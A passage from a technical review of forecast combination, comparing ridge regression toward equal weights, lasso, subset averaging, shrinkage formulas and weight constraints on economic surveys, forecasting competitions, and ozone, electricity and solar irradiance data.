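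| Simple average of all 25 | 1.612 | 1.612 | 1.612 |

In hindsight, the best penalty for egalitarian ridge was the largest on the grid, about 3.3 million, which reproduces the simple average. This is consistent with the result that some finite penalty always beats the average, because that result concerns expected errors when the best weights are constant. Diebold and Shin had a single record, on which past deviations evidently didn't help predict later ones.

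In real time, egalitarian ridge was 9 to 12 percent worse than the simple average it was meant to improve on. Cross-validation should have chosen very large penalties but didn't. It had only 20 observations, and one-year growth rates in neighbouring quarters overlap, so the quarter left out resembles those still in the sample and a weakly penalised fit looks better than it is. The egalitarian methods did somewhat better when the neighbouring quarters were also left out, which fits this explanation. The real-time lasso was less accurate than the worst individual forecaster, whose RMSE was 1.850.

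Ordinary ridge had the best real-time result in the table, with an error 6 percent below the simple average's, even though it shrinks the weights toward zero, supposedly the wrong target. It did better in real time than with a penalty chosen in hindsight because the real-time penalty could change over time. But the gain disappeared with the other cross-validation method, so it is weak evidence for ridge.

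### Averaging a few good forecasters

The promising hindsight results came from discarding most forecasters and averaging the rest. The lasso kept about three on average and cut the RMSE by 8 percent. Those it kept weren't simply the most accurate, since the best individual forecaster was selected in only 11 quarters, less often than the worst.

Diebold and Shin therefore dropped the penalty and looked for such groups directly. One method averages the forecasters with the lowest errors over the past 20 quarters. Its RMSE was 1.496 with two forecasters and 1.530 with six. Another method uses the subset average with the lowest past error, as Elliott and Liao did in their simulations. With 25 forecasters, there are 53,130 subsets of five alone. Allowing up to six members gave an RMSE of 1.510, about 6 percent below that of the simple average. The chosen subsets had two members on average.

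Both methods need a group size, but their results depend on it far less than the regressions' results depend on λ. However, Diebold and Shin arrived at the methods after seeing that strong selection followed by averaging worked best on this survey, then tested them on the same survey and period.

The revised paper, *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination* (Diebold and Shin, 2018), appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2019. The 2018 working paper uses 23 forecasters, evaluates them through 2016, and measures outcomes with data from early 2018, after most revisions. Egalitarian ridge with the best penalty in hindsight again has the same RMSE as the simple average, 1.50. The best subset of up to six forecasters has an RMSE of 1.44, but the p-value against the simple average is 0.27. The strongest result, an RMSE of 1.36 with a p-value of 0.07, comes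 from choosing the subset on only the last two quarters, one of sixteen window lengths in the table. A version that also chooses the window from past data has an RMSE of 1.38, with a p-value of 0.11. With only 65 quarters to test on, these results don't settle whether the gain is real.

### A formula for the amount of shrinkage

If cross-validation fails on short records, a forecaster might calculate the right amount of shrinkage instead. Blanc and Setzer worked on this from 2016. The open derivation is in Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Setzer. It moves the Bates–Granger weights a share κ of the way to 1/N, so that κ = 0 leaves them alone and κ = 1 gives the simple average. For two forecasts, if v is the variance of the estimated weight and D the variance of the difference between the forecasts,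 the expected loss is

$$L_{\text{opt}}+D\,\big(\kappa^2\delta^2+(1-\kappa)^2v\big).$$

The three parts are the error that no weights can remove, the bias from shrinking, and the estimation error. The best share is

$$\kappa^*=\frac{v}{v+\delta^2},$$

which produces the same weights as ridge at its best penalty. With more forecasts the two methods differ, because κ shrinks every deviation equally, as Diebold and Pauly's method does.

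In the running example, Blanc gives 35 observations as the record length at which unshrunk weights break even with the simple average. That is one more than the exact figure for a regression without a constant, because the variance formula matches a regression that also fits a constant. Weights shrunk halfway to 1/N break even after roughly a third as many observations.

Shrinkage also protects against changes in the best weights. If the forecaster uses κ* and the best deviation then falls below δ, the formula shows that the shrunk weights still beat the simple average as long as the new deviation is more than half the old one. In the example, the best weight on the better forecaster can drop from 0.667 to 0.583 before the average does equally well. Plain regression at 32 observations only matches the average if nothing changes. Blanc also defines a robust share, the smallest amount of shrinkage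 that still matches the average if any one error variance or correlation changes by a chosen amount.

Blanc illustrated the formulas with errors on 1,428 monthly series from the M3 Competition, a large comparison of forecasting methods. The best share fell as the record grew and, if the record was long enough, as the number of forecasts grew. The second finding needs caution because Blanc estimated each covariance matrix from 18 forecasts and then treated it as the truth. With ten methods, this means estimating 55 numbers from 18 observations, so some of the differences between methods that appear to justify unequal weights are noise.

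Blanc and Setzer (2016), in *When to choose the simple average in forecast combination*, turn the calculations into rules based on the record length and the possible change in the errors. They report that these rules beat every other strategy they considered. Their 2020 article, *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination*, tests the best share on the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters. The usual assumptions about the errors probably fail for the survey data, but the method beat both equal and Bates–Granger weights when the assumptions held, for instance after standardising the training data. The formula removes the need for cross-validation but needs the true covariances, and replacing them with estimates brings back the problem of the estimated penalty.

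### Shrinking some weights to equality and others to zero

Pulling every weight toward 1/N keeps poor forecasters in the combination, and stronger shrinkage gives them more weight. Schulz, Setzer and Balla, in *Linear Hybrid Shrinkage of Weights for Forecast Selection and Combination* (2022), rank the forecasters, then move the weights of the best p toward 1/p and the rest toward zero, all by the same share κ of the distance. They choose p and κ by cross-validation. Unless κ is 1, even a low-ranked forecaster keeps some weight, which limits the damage from a wrong selection.

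They compared methods in 500 simulated settings with 8 to 16 forecasters, 30 to 70 training observations and error correlations from 0.4 to 0.9. The least accurate forecaster had 2 to 5 times the error variance of the most accurate. The average squared errors were:

| Method | Mean squared error | Settings won |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid shrinkage, ranked by past error | 0.714 | 179 |
| Egalitarian lasso | 0.725 | 118 |
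| Linear shrinkage toward 1/N | 0.727 | 51 |
| Hybrid shrinkage, ranked by contribution to the combination | 0.729 | 25 |
| Lasso selection, then egalitarian ridge | 0.733 | 80 |
| Bates–Granger weights | 0.772 | 45 |
| Lasso selection, then simple average | 1.231 | 0 |
| Simple average | 1.317 | 2 |

Which method did best depended mainly on the correlation between the forecasters' errors. With 16 forecasters and a correlation of 0.4, hybrid shrinkage had an error of 0.664 and the egalitarian lasso 0.706. With a correlation of 0.9, hybrid shrinkage had the larger error, 0.475 against 0.430. When errors are highly correlated, the best combination puts large negative weights on the poor forecasters, and hybrid shrinkage pulls those weights toward zero.

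The simple average does badly here because the simulated forecasters differ so much in accuracy. In the euro-area survey, the worst of the 25 forecasters had only 1.6 times the mean squared error of the best, a smaller gap than in any of the 500 settings. The simulated covariances also never change. So the ranking of the shrinkage methods is informative for panels with clearly better and worse members, but the results don't show that any of these methods would beat the average on a survey. The simulations did not include egalitarian ridge applied to all the forecasters.

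### Constraints as an alternative to a penalty

A forecaster can also limit estimation error by ruling out some weights. In *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) compare five kinds of regression weights: unconstrained, summing to one, non-negative, non-negative and summing to one, and with squares that sum to one. The simple average of N forecasts breaks the last rule, since its squared weights sum to 1/N. Tighter constraints generally raise the bias and lower the variance. They prove that requiring the weights to sum to one never increases the variance of the regression forecast, given the base forecasts. For non-negative weights, they give only loose upper bounds on the variance. If ten growth forecasts lie between 1 and 3 percent, a convex combination (non-negative weights that sum to one) can't have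 a variance above 1, whereas their bound is at least 10.

Requiring the weights to be non-negative also selects among the forecasters, because a weight that would otherwise be negative usually becomes exactly zero. Requiring only that the weights sum to one doesn't do this.

Zou and colleagues also interpret each constraint as a prior belief. Non-negativity gives negative weights a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can change, whereas enough data can override ridge's normal prior. For the earlier pair with error variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.9, the best weights have a loss of 0.54, while convex weights cannot get below 1 however long the record is. The best ridge penalty for this pair is only 0.47, so after 32 observations ridge keeps 99 percent of the estimated deviation and has an expected loss of about 0.56.

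Zou and colleagues cite a result by Jagannathan and Ma that the convex weights are the unconstrained weights for a different covariance matrix. For this pair, the worse model's variance drops from 4 to 2.4 and the covariance from 1.8 to 1, so the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.65. This is a sensible correction if the estimated correlation of 0.9 was mostly noise, but if it was real, the constraint discards the most useful information in the data.

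The non-negativity constraint hardly matters in the break-even example. The weaker forecaster's best weight is 1/3, and its estimate has a standard error of 1/6 at 32 observations, so the estimate is negative only about 2 percent of the time. The constraint doesn't change the other 98 percent of estimates, while the best ridge penalty halves the excess loss.

A compromise is to allow negative weights down to some limit. *Too similar to combine?* (2020), by Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, finds that cutting off negative weights reduces the variance of the estimated weights. Because a cut-off at zero is arbitrary, they tune the cut-off, and report improvements of up to 20 percent over equal weights for GDP growth in the European Central Bank survey. That is far more than Diebold and Shin found with their subsets, but the cut-off is one more parameter to choose from the same short record.

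## Evidence from short economic records

Theory favours ridge regression that shrinks toward equal weights when the best weights stay constant and the penalty is about right. Economic forecasters cannot rely on either condition, and their records are short. Forty years of quarterly data contain only 160 outcomes. Researchers have often compared weighting methods on such data, but only some included ridge, and results for other estimated weights may not apply to it.

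### Output growth in seven countries and the European survey

Stock and Watson, who named the forecast combination puzzle, used up to 73 predictors of output growth for each of seven countries. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average did worse than an autoregression, which uses only past growth. Combinations of the same forecasts often beat the autoregression.

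Estimation error is a reason to avoid regression weights here. With 73 forecasts and 120 past quarters, the exact formula from the break-even analysis gives an extra loss of 72/47, or about 150 percent, of the loss with the best weights. Estimation error can't fully explain the results, though, because weighting each forecast by its own past errors takes only one estimate per forecast, and the best combinations were still the ones that reacted least to recent performance. A forecast's good spells evidently didn't last. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain with a theory that assumes a stationary environment, one whose statistical properties never change. Their finding is evidence against ridge with a short window and a small penalty, but not against a heavy penalty toward 1/N, which also makes the weights react very little.

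Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested a wider range of methods in *Combining expert forecasts*, using the European Central Bank survey that Diebold and Shin later used. They tried principal components, trimmed means, weights based on past accuracy, least squares and Bayesian shrinkage, which is the closest of these to ridge. Few of the methods beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment. The evidence of gains was stronger for inflation, but they warned against assuming that the gains would persist. They also applied White's reality check, a test that allows for the best of many methods looking good by chance. As quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), they concluded that there was "only a very modest case for considering combinations other than equal weighting".

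### Egalitarian ridge with hundreds of outcomes

Ridge toward equal weights is older than the name Diebold and Shin gave it. Chan, Stock and Watson (1999), in *A dynamic factor model framework for forecast combination*, compared it with least squares, the simple average, the median, principal components regression and the James–Stein estimator. The last of these also shrinks the least-squares weights toward 1/N, but uses a formula instead of a tuned penalty. The share of each deviation that it removes is

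$$\frac{N-2}{T-N+2}\cdot\frac1W,$$

where W is the sum of squared differences between the regression's fitted values and the simple average, divided by the regression's sum of squared errors. With ten forecasts and 40 outcomes, the first factor is 0.25. If equal weights are in fact the best, W will be around 10/30, and the formula removes about 75 percent of the estimated deviations. If the regression fits very differently from the average, so that W = 1, it removes 25 percent.

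The formula matters because ridge with an estimated penalty could do worse than plain regression when there is only one free weight. With three or more weights, James–Stein-type shrinkage has a lower expected error than least squares whatever the true weights are, provided that the weights are constant and the errors are normal. This result does not guarantee a lower expected error than the simple average.

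Chan and colleagues set the ridge penalty to k times the average diagonal entry of M'M, with k equal to 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Suppose 49 forecasts all have a correlation of 0.9. Ridge then keeps half of the estimated differences between the weights with k = 0.1, and 9 percent with k = 1. In both cases it keeps at least 97 percent of the deviation in their sum. This penalty grows with the length of the record, so those shares do not rise as more outcomes arrive. In the two-forecast analysis, the best penalty did not grow, so the weights could move toward their best values over time.

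In simulations by Chan and colleagues, many of the methods improved greatly on least squares, especially with many forecasts, and principal components regression was most often the best. The researchers also tested the methods on 215 monthly US economic series, with 49 forecasts of each, all computed from the series' own past. The best combinations were considerably better than the best individual forecasts, but many combination methods performed about equally well, so the exact form of shrinkage seems to have mattered little on these data.

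Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, give a clearer test that includes results for ridge itself. They forecast five monthly US series: real personal income, two consumer price indices, industrial production and unemployment. Each of the 119 base forecasts comes from a regression on a single predictor. They estimate the weights on a rolling window of 480 months and test the forecasts on the 120 months from 2010 to 2019.

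Their own method starts from the simple average and adds weighted deviations of the individual forecasts from it:

$$\hat y_t=\bar m_t+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i\,(m_{i,t}-\bar m_t).$$

Lee and Lee estimate the β's with the lasso, an adaptive version of the lasso, ridge or boosting. Boosting starts at the simple average and repeatedly takes a small step along whichever deviation most reduces the past error. The deviations always sum to zero, so adding the same number to every β doesn't change the combined forecast, and the ridge penalty selects the β's that sum to zero. The ridge version is therefore egalitarian ridge with the added rule that the weights sum to one. Lee and Lee also ran egalitarian ridge without that rule, so comparing the two versions shows how the rule affects accuracy.

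This table gives the mean squared error relative to the simple average, averaged here over the five series:

| Weights | 1 month ahead | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.59 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| Egalitarian ridge | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Egalitarian ridge, weights sum to one | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Lasso selection, then egalitarian ridge | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Boosting on the deviations | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
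| Lasso on the deviations | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

Least squares did worse than estimation error can explain. Estimating 119 weights from 480 outcomes should add about a third to the loss, but in 13 of the 15 combinations of series and horizon, the least squares error was more than a third above that of the simple average. The relationship between forecasts and outcomes probably changed over the 40-year window.

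Egalitarian ridge beat the simple average in 10 of the 15 cases. Its largest gain was 12.5 percent and its largest loss 2.9 percent. The gains came mostly from prices and unemployment, while for industrial production egalitarian ridge was slightly worse at every horizon. Leaving the sum of the weights free gave a lower error than fixing it at one, also in 10 of the 15 cases. This is plausible because each forecast uses a different predictor, much as in the earlier example with two separate signals.

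Lasso selection followed by egalitarian ridge did badly in Diebold and Shin's real-time test but well in this one. Their test had 20 outcomes for 25 forecasters, while this one has four outcomes for each forecast being combined. By that measure this record is not short, so the result is weak support for using ridge on a small survey.

Choosing the best method after seeing the results also overstates its accuracy. If a dozen equally good methods have relative errors that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percent, the best will look about 5 percent better than it really is. The effect is smaller, but still present, when methods use the same forecasts, because their errors are related. Lee and Lee compare four versions of their method with the simple average in 15 cases, making 60 comparisons. At the 10 percent level, 19 of these show a significant gain, against about six expected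 by chance. At three months ahead, however, only two of 20 do, which is the number expected by chance.

### Ridge with 16 or 21 outcomes

A very short record is a much harder test. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, include ridge as a benchmark under its machine-learning name, stacking. Their first data set comes from the M5 competition of 2020, in which 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of Walmart sales. They combine the forecasts of the top 5 to 50 teams on 154 aggregate series, such as sales per store or per department. They estimate the weights on the first 21 days and test them on the last seven.

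Their second data set is the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025. It covers nominal GDP growth, the change in unemployment and consumer price inflation, for the current quarter and the next. The weights come from the preceding 16 quarters.

Besides ridge, the table shows two methods that use convex weights or something close to them. Common-correlation weights use each forecaster's past error variance but assume one correlation for every pair. With 15 forecasters this takes 16 estimates instead of 120. The last column is Su and colleagues' own method. All figures are errors relative to the simple average, computed from scaled RMSEs:

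| Test | Ridge | Common-correlation weights | Past and current forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, 5 teams | 1.24 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Walmart, 10 teams | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Walmart, 15 teams | 2.66 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Walmart, 20 teams | 6.54 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Walmart, 50 teams | 2.14 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| GDP, current quarter | 2.53 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| GDP, next quarter | 1.41 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment, current quarter | 4.14 | 1.18 | 0.92 |
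| Unemployment, next quarter | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 1.58 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Inflation, next quarter | 1.34 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Ridge was the worst of these methods in ten of the eleven tests and the best in one. Su and colleagues attributed its weak results on the Walmart data to unconstrained weights and overfitting, and the pattern across team numbers supports this explanation. The error peaks with 20 teams, where a regression with a constant has 21 coefficients for 21 outcomes. Without a penalty, it can fit the past exactly, usually with huge weights of opposite signs. With 50 teams, many weight vectors fit exactly, and ridge picks the smallest, which harms the forecasts less.

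A proper penalty should prevent that peak, so the penalty was probably far too small. Su and colleagues used RidgeCV, a routine in the scikit-learn software library that by default tries only penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10. Suppose the gap between two teams' forecasts of a store's sales varies by about 100 units from day to day. If the data are in units, a penalty of 10 shrinks the estimated difference between the teams' weights by one part in ten thousand, which makes ridge practically the same as least squares.

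The same three penalty values can be too large for unemployment. If 30 forecasters expect changes of about 0.1 percentage points in each of 16 quarters, a penalty of 10 cuts the sum of the weights by two thirds. In the second quarter of 2020, unemployment rose by about nine points, and a forecast of nine would have become a forecast of three. This may be why ridge did so badly for the current quarter, when forecasters could already see the jump, and comparatively well for the next quarter, when they had not foreseen it.

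These results are therefore strong evidence against running a default ridge routine on short records, but much weaker evidence against ridge regression in general. The routine shrank the weights toward zero, its range of penalties wasn't adjusted for the units of the data, and Su and colleagues didn't test egalitarian ridge. They did test two similar methods, Diebold and Pauly's shrinkage of least squares toward 1/N and Blanc and Setzer's formula for the amount of shrinkage, but left both out of their tables because they did worse than common-correlation weights.

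### Using the current forecasts as well as past errors

Su and colleagues' own method uses a kind of information that ridge ignores when it sets the weights: how far each current forecast lies from the others. In its simplest form, it chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2\,(m_{i,t}-\bar m_t)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-s_i)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is a target weight based on past accuracy, in their tests the common-correlation weight. The first term lowers the weight of a forecast far from the average, and the second pulls the weights toward the targets.

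Suppose three forecasters predict growth of 2.0, 2.2 and 3.6 percent, λ is 1 and the targets are equal. The third forecaster's weight falls from 0.33 to 0.24, and the combined forecast falls from 2.60 to 2.46. If the third forecaster instead has a good record and a target of 0.5, with 0.25 for each of the others, its weight is 0.33 and the combined forecast is 2.61.

The method beat the simple average in all eleven tests, by up to 8 percent, but the margin for inflation one quarter ahead was only 0.3 percent. Su and colleagues averaged six versions of the method, which avoided choosing the best one after seeing the results. They got similar results when they instead used validation data to pick a version.

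The Walmart test involves some hindsight, because the teams were chosen by their final ranking in the competition, which depends on the same 28 days, including the test week. All the combination methods benefit from this, and the simple average probably benefits most, since it has no other protection against weak forecasters. The 154 series also overlap (total sales are the sum of the states' sales), and a single week of testing can't show whether the ranking of methods would last.

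Past accuracy was more useful on the Walmart data, where the panel was fixed. There, common-correlation weights matched or beat the simple average with ten or more teams, but on the survey they did worse than the simple average in four of the six tests. This agrees with Stock and Watson's result that combinations do better when they depend little on past performance.

### Weights learned across many series

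Learning the weights from many series at once provides more data to estimate them. The best-known large test is the M4 competition of 2018, which had 100,000 series. Some of its yearly series had only 13 past values, far too few to estimate weights on nine methods separately for each one.

Montero-Manso and colleagues instead trained a single model on all the series. It takes features of a series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and returns convex weights for nine standard forecasting methods. Their entry finished second with a score of 0.838. Lower scores are better, and a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change scores 1. Fiorucci and Louzada, who set the weights from each series' own errors in repeated hold-out tests, came fifth with 0.843. Petropoulos and Svetunkov used the median of four methods' forecasts, with no estimated weights, and came sixth with 0.848.

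Learning the weights across series therefore did 0.6 percent better than learning them within each series and 1.2 percent better than the median. The three entries combined different base forecasts, so even these small differences may not come from the weights. The winning entry, by Smyl, scored 0.821 with a neural network trained across series, which suggests that such training improves the forecasts themselves more than it improves the weights.

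None of these three entries used ridge, but a forecaster could apply their idea to it by fitting one set of weights to all the series together, then shrinking each series' weights toward that set instead of toward 1/N. The formulas for egalitarian ridge hold for any target weights. Whether this helps depends on how similar the best weights are across the series. Estimating common weights from thousands of series removes most of the estimation error but adds bias wherever a series' best weights differ from the common ones.

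### Adding back part of the last error

The methods so far are meant to improve the weights. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev keep the weights unchanged and add half of the last combined error to the next forecast. If the simple average was 1 point too low last time, they raise the next forecast by 0.5. On Bates and Granger's airline data, the mean squared error was 188 for the better of the two models, 150 for their simple average and 103 for the corrected average.

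The correction works if errors persist. If the correlation between one error and the next is ρ, and the forecaster adds back a share γ, the mean squared error changes by a factor of

$$1+\gamma^2-2\gamma\rho.$$

With γ = 0.5, the correction helps only if ρ is above 0.25. With ρ = 0.5, it lowers the RMSE by about 13 percent.

Liu and Vasnev tested this on the US survey, forecasting one quarter ahead. For unemployment, they took six forecasters who answered in at least 70 of the 80 quarters from 2000 to 2019, and evaluated the forecasts from 2006. Combining the forecasts with Bates–Granger weights estimated by least squares gave a mean squared error 3 percent above the simple average's. Adding back half of the last error brought this to 41 percent below, and estimating the weights and the correction together brought it to 47 percent below. Correcting the simple average lowered its own error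 by 49 percent, so the estimated weights did not improve on a corrected average.

Moreover, the calculation uses an error that the forecaster doesn't have yet. The survey takes place in the middle of a quarter, before anyone knows that quarter's outcome, and the last error depends on it. Liu and Vasnev point this out and repeat the test for the simple average in two ways. One replaces the missing outcome with the forecasters' own estimate of the current quarter. The other goes back one more quarter, to the last error that is already public. These are the RMSEs relative to the uncorrected simple average for 1969 to mid-2025 (from 1981 for inflation), excluding 2020 to 2022 and always adding back half of the error:

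| Variable | Last error known at once | Estimate in place of the outcome | Last public error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Real GDP | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Inflation | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

With public errors only, the correction makes every forecast worse. Even with the best share chosen in hindsight, it gains at most about 1 percent. This is because, by the formula, the first column implies a correlation of about 0.5 between successive errors for the first three variables, but the last column implies only 0.04 to 0.13 between errors two quarters apart. Part of the higher correlation is unavoidable, because news that arrives just after a survey, too late for any forecaster to use, affects the outcomes of both the current quarter and the next.

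The regression result depends on the same unavailable error, so it doesn't show that a forecaster could have made estimated weights work in practice. The correction may still be useful where outcomes arrive promptly, as with daily sales, or during unusual periods. For inflation between 2022 and mid-2025, adding back 40 percent of the last public error lowered the RMSE by 12 percent, but this covers only 14 quarters, and the 40 percent share was chosen in hindsight as the best.

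Liu and Vasnev did not compare their method with ridge. The two could be used together by subtracting γ times the previous values from the outcomes and the base forecasts, then fitting ridge to the differences. This would require setting both γ and the penalty. In Liu and Vasnev's simulations, when the persistence of the errors dropped halfway through the record, adding back a fixed half of the previous error raised the mean squared error by 11 percent after the drop, compared with 21 percent when the share was estimated from past data.

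### Revised data and forecasters who come and go

Statistical offices revise many economic outcomes, sometimes years later. Both Su and colleagues and Liu and Vasnev use first releases as the outcomes, which keeps their tests close to what forecasters could know. Different weights may perform best in tests on revised data. For ridge, the coefficients from the scenario intervals also give the effect of a revision. If the outcome of step s changes by Δ, the combined forecast for step t changes by $m_t'A_{t-1}^{-1}m_s\,\Delta$. In the two-model example, revising the second outcome from 1 to 1.5 raises the forecast for step 3 from 1.60 to 1.70. A forecaster can therefore see in advance which past figures would change the forecast most if revised.

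Panels whose members change are harder to deal with. Liu and Vasnev keep forecasters with long records and fill the gaps with their earlier forecasts. But nobody in 2006 knew who would still be answering in 2019, so this choice also depends on hindsight. Su and colleagues keep everyone who answers in the current quarter and has answered at least once in the recent window. When tuning their method, they fill a missing forecast with the average of the others, and they give a forecaster without a usable record a target weight based on average accuracy.

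Filling gaps with the average of the available forecasts suits egalitarian ridge particularly well when the weights sum to one. In Lee and Lee's form, an absent forecaster's deviation from the average is zero, so its term drops out. Suppose three forecasters have β's of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, which gives weights of 0.53, 0.23 and 0.23. If the third doesn't answer, the weights on the other two become 0.65 and 0.35, without rerunning the regression.

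A new forecaster starts with a β of zero, and ridge shrinks β more for a forecaster who has missed many quarters, because there is less evidence for it. With a single β, ridge keeps half of the least-squares estimate when the sum of squared deviations equals the penalty. If the forecaster misses half of the quarters and the sum halves as a result, ridge keeps a third. Neither Su and colleagues nor Liu and Vasnev tried this on the survey, and Lee and Lee's 119 forecasts have no gaps.

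## Evidence from energy, air-quality and weather forecasting

A quarterly survey takes twelve years to produce 48 outcomes, while an electricity company measures demand for 48 half-hours every day and a network of ozone monitors can report over 200 readings a day. With this much data, the error from estimating weights should be small, so the break-even condition favours estimated weights over simple averaging.

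The ozone data come from the study by Mallet and colleagues, and Stoltz gives a fuller set of comparisons on the same data. The 48 models forecast the next day's peak concentration at 241 stations in France and Germany over 126 days in the summer of 2001. They differ in their chemistry, input data and numerical methods. All stations share one set of weights, and the errors below cover the last 96 days.

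Two studies combine forecasts of French electricity demand issued at noon for the next 24 hours. Stoltz's slides, *Robust sequential learning with applications to the forecasting of air quality*, combine 24 models over 320 days in 2007 and 2008. *Contributions à l'agrégation séquentielle robuste d'experts* (Gaillard, 2015) combines between 3 and 133 models over 244 days in 2011 and 2012, in a chapter written with Yannig Goude.

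Thorey (2017), in *Ensemble forecasting using sequential aggregation for photovoltaic power applications*, combined 158 forecasts from six weather centres to predict solar irradiance, the power of the sunlight reaching the ground, averaged over each morning. A discounted version of egalitarian ridge used 350 days of data to learn separate weights for each of 23,749 grid points over France and its surroundings, with satellite estimates as the outcomes.

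These are the RMSEs:

| Test | Models | Simple average | Single model | Convex weights | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (µg/m³) | 48 | 24.41 | 22.43 | 21.77 | 20.81 |
| Electricity, 2007–08 (MW) | 24 | 724 | 782 | 637 | not tested |
| Electricity, 2011–12 (MW) | 3 | not reported | 744 | 626 | 638 |
| Electricity, 2011–12 (MW) | 133 | not reported | 744 | 565 | 557 |
| Solar irradiance (W/m²) | 30 of the 158 | 66.9 | 78.0 | not tested | 62.5 |

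The single model is the one that was best in hindsight, except for irradiance, where it is the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The ozone and electricity methods choose their parameters from past errors. Thorey used a fixed penalty and discount that were also close to the best values on 2011 data, so a forecaster could have found them in advance.

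Estimated weights were more accurate than the simple average in every test that included both. Compared with the simple average, ridge had 15 percent lower error for ozone and 7 percent lower error for irradiance, and convex weights had 11 percent lower error for ozone and 12 percent lower error for electricity.

### How much a day of data is worth

A forecaster learns less from these readings than from the same number of independent ones. On the ozone data, ridge's mean squared error is 17 percent higher than that of the best fixed linear weights in hindsight, which have an RMSE of 19.24. If the 241 stations gave independent outcomes each day, estimating 48 weights would explain a gap of only about half a percent. But neighbouring stations share the same weather, so their forecast errors are similar, and the best weights may also change during the summer.

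In Gaillard's three-model test, ridge's mean squared error is 2.9 percent above that of the best fixed weights. A rough rule is that learning N weights over T steps adds N ln T to the total squared error. This gives an excess of 0.2 percent if each of the 11,712 half-hours counts as a separate outcome, and 6.8 percent if each day counts only once. So a day of half-hourly data seems to count as more than one outcome but far fewer than 48.

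Ridge had an error 12 to 14 MW higher than the three convex methods, which had errors between 624 and 626 MW, even though it had only three weights to learn. The best linear weights were no better than the best convex ones (both had an error of 629 MW), so ridge had nothing to gain from allowing negative weights or weights that don't sum to one. It still had to estimate its weights without those constraints. The gap is only a little larger than the 95 percent margin of about 10 MW that Gaillard gives for each error.

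In Thorey's results, by contrast, ridge did better than the theory suggests. One run combined 134 forecasts at each grid point with only 350 outcomes. By the formula for unpenalised regression, estimating that many weights would add about 60 percent to the mean squared error even with all 350 outcomes. Ridge nevertheless had an RMSE of 61.7, 8 percent below that of the simple average.

The penalty explains most of this. Suppose the forecasts are around 350 W/m² and two of them typically differ by 60 W/m². With Thorey's penalty of 6 million, ridge keeps over 99 percent of the estimated deviation in the sum of the weights, but only about a tenth of the deviation in the difference between those two forecasts' weights. The ridge combination is therefore close to a simple average multiplied by a well-estimated factor, with small adjustments for the forecasts' relative quality.

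The best weights in hindsight are a misleading target when there are so many forecasts. Fitting 158 weights to 350 outcomes gives an RMSE of 33.9, but much of that fit is to noise. Thorey reduced the forecasts to 32 combinations that contain 95 percent of their variation. The best fixed weights on those combinations had an RMSE of 54.4, which is a more realistic limit for ridge.

### Differences between the models

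The worst ozone model has 2.5 times the mean squared error of the best, compared with 1.6 times for the professional economic forecasters in the euro-area survey. Averaged over all days and places, the highest ozone forecasts are about twice the lowest. The simple average therefore has a higher error than the best single model. Picking one model isn't a good solution either, because the most accurate model varies across Europe.

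On the electricity data, the simple average beat the best model by 7 percent. This comparison slightly favours the average, because some models forecast only at certain times of the year, mostly when demand is harder to predict, and each model's error is measured only over the half-hours it forecast. Stoltz didn't test ridge on these data because of the missing forecasts. Convex weights are easy to rescale when a model is missing, but attempts to extend the linear methods to this case had not been satisfactory.

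Spread in quality is not the only source of gains. Gaillard started from three good models: an additive regression, a regression on whole daily curves, and a method that looks for similar past days. The chapter then creates new versions of them in four ways:

- Bagging retrains each model on random samples of the past days.
- Specialisation gives more weight in training to particular conditions, such as hot or cold days.
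- Boosting trains a model to offset another model's errors. If the first model forecast 50 and demand was 52, the new model might train on 54, so that the average of the two is right.
- A two-step model first forecasts demand from the weather and the calendar, then corrects the result using the last 30 days.

None of the new models was much more accurate than the best original one. Adding them to the original three gave these RMSEs in MW, where ML-Poly is a convex method that gives weight only to models that would have improved on the combination so far:

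| Models added | Total models | Best fixed convex weights | Best fixed linear weights | ML-Poly | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 629 | 629 | 626 | 638 |
| Two-step | 4 | 596 | 595 | 605 | 605 |
| Specialised | 27 | 604 | 582 | 602 | 613 |
| Boosted | 48 | 543 | 528 | 588 | 578 |
| Bagged | 63 | 601 | 571 | 612 | 629 |
| All of these | 133 | 521 | 479 | 565 | 557 |

The benefit of adding models depends on how different their errors are. Adding one two-step model helped ridge more than adding 60 bagged models, because the bagged models were nearly copies of the originals. Boosted models, which are designed to make different errors, helped most.

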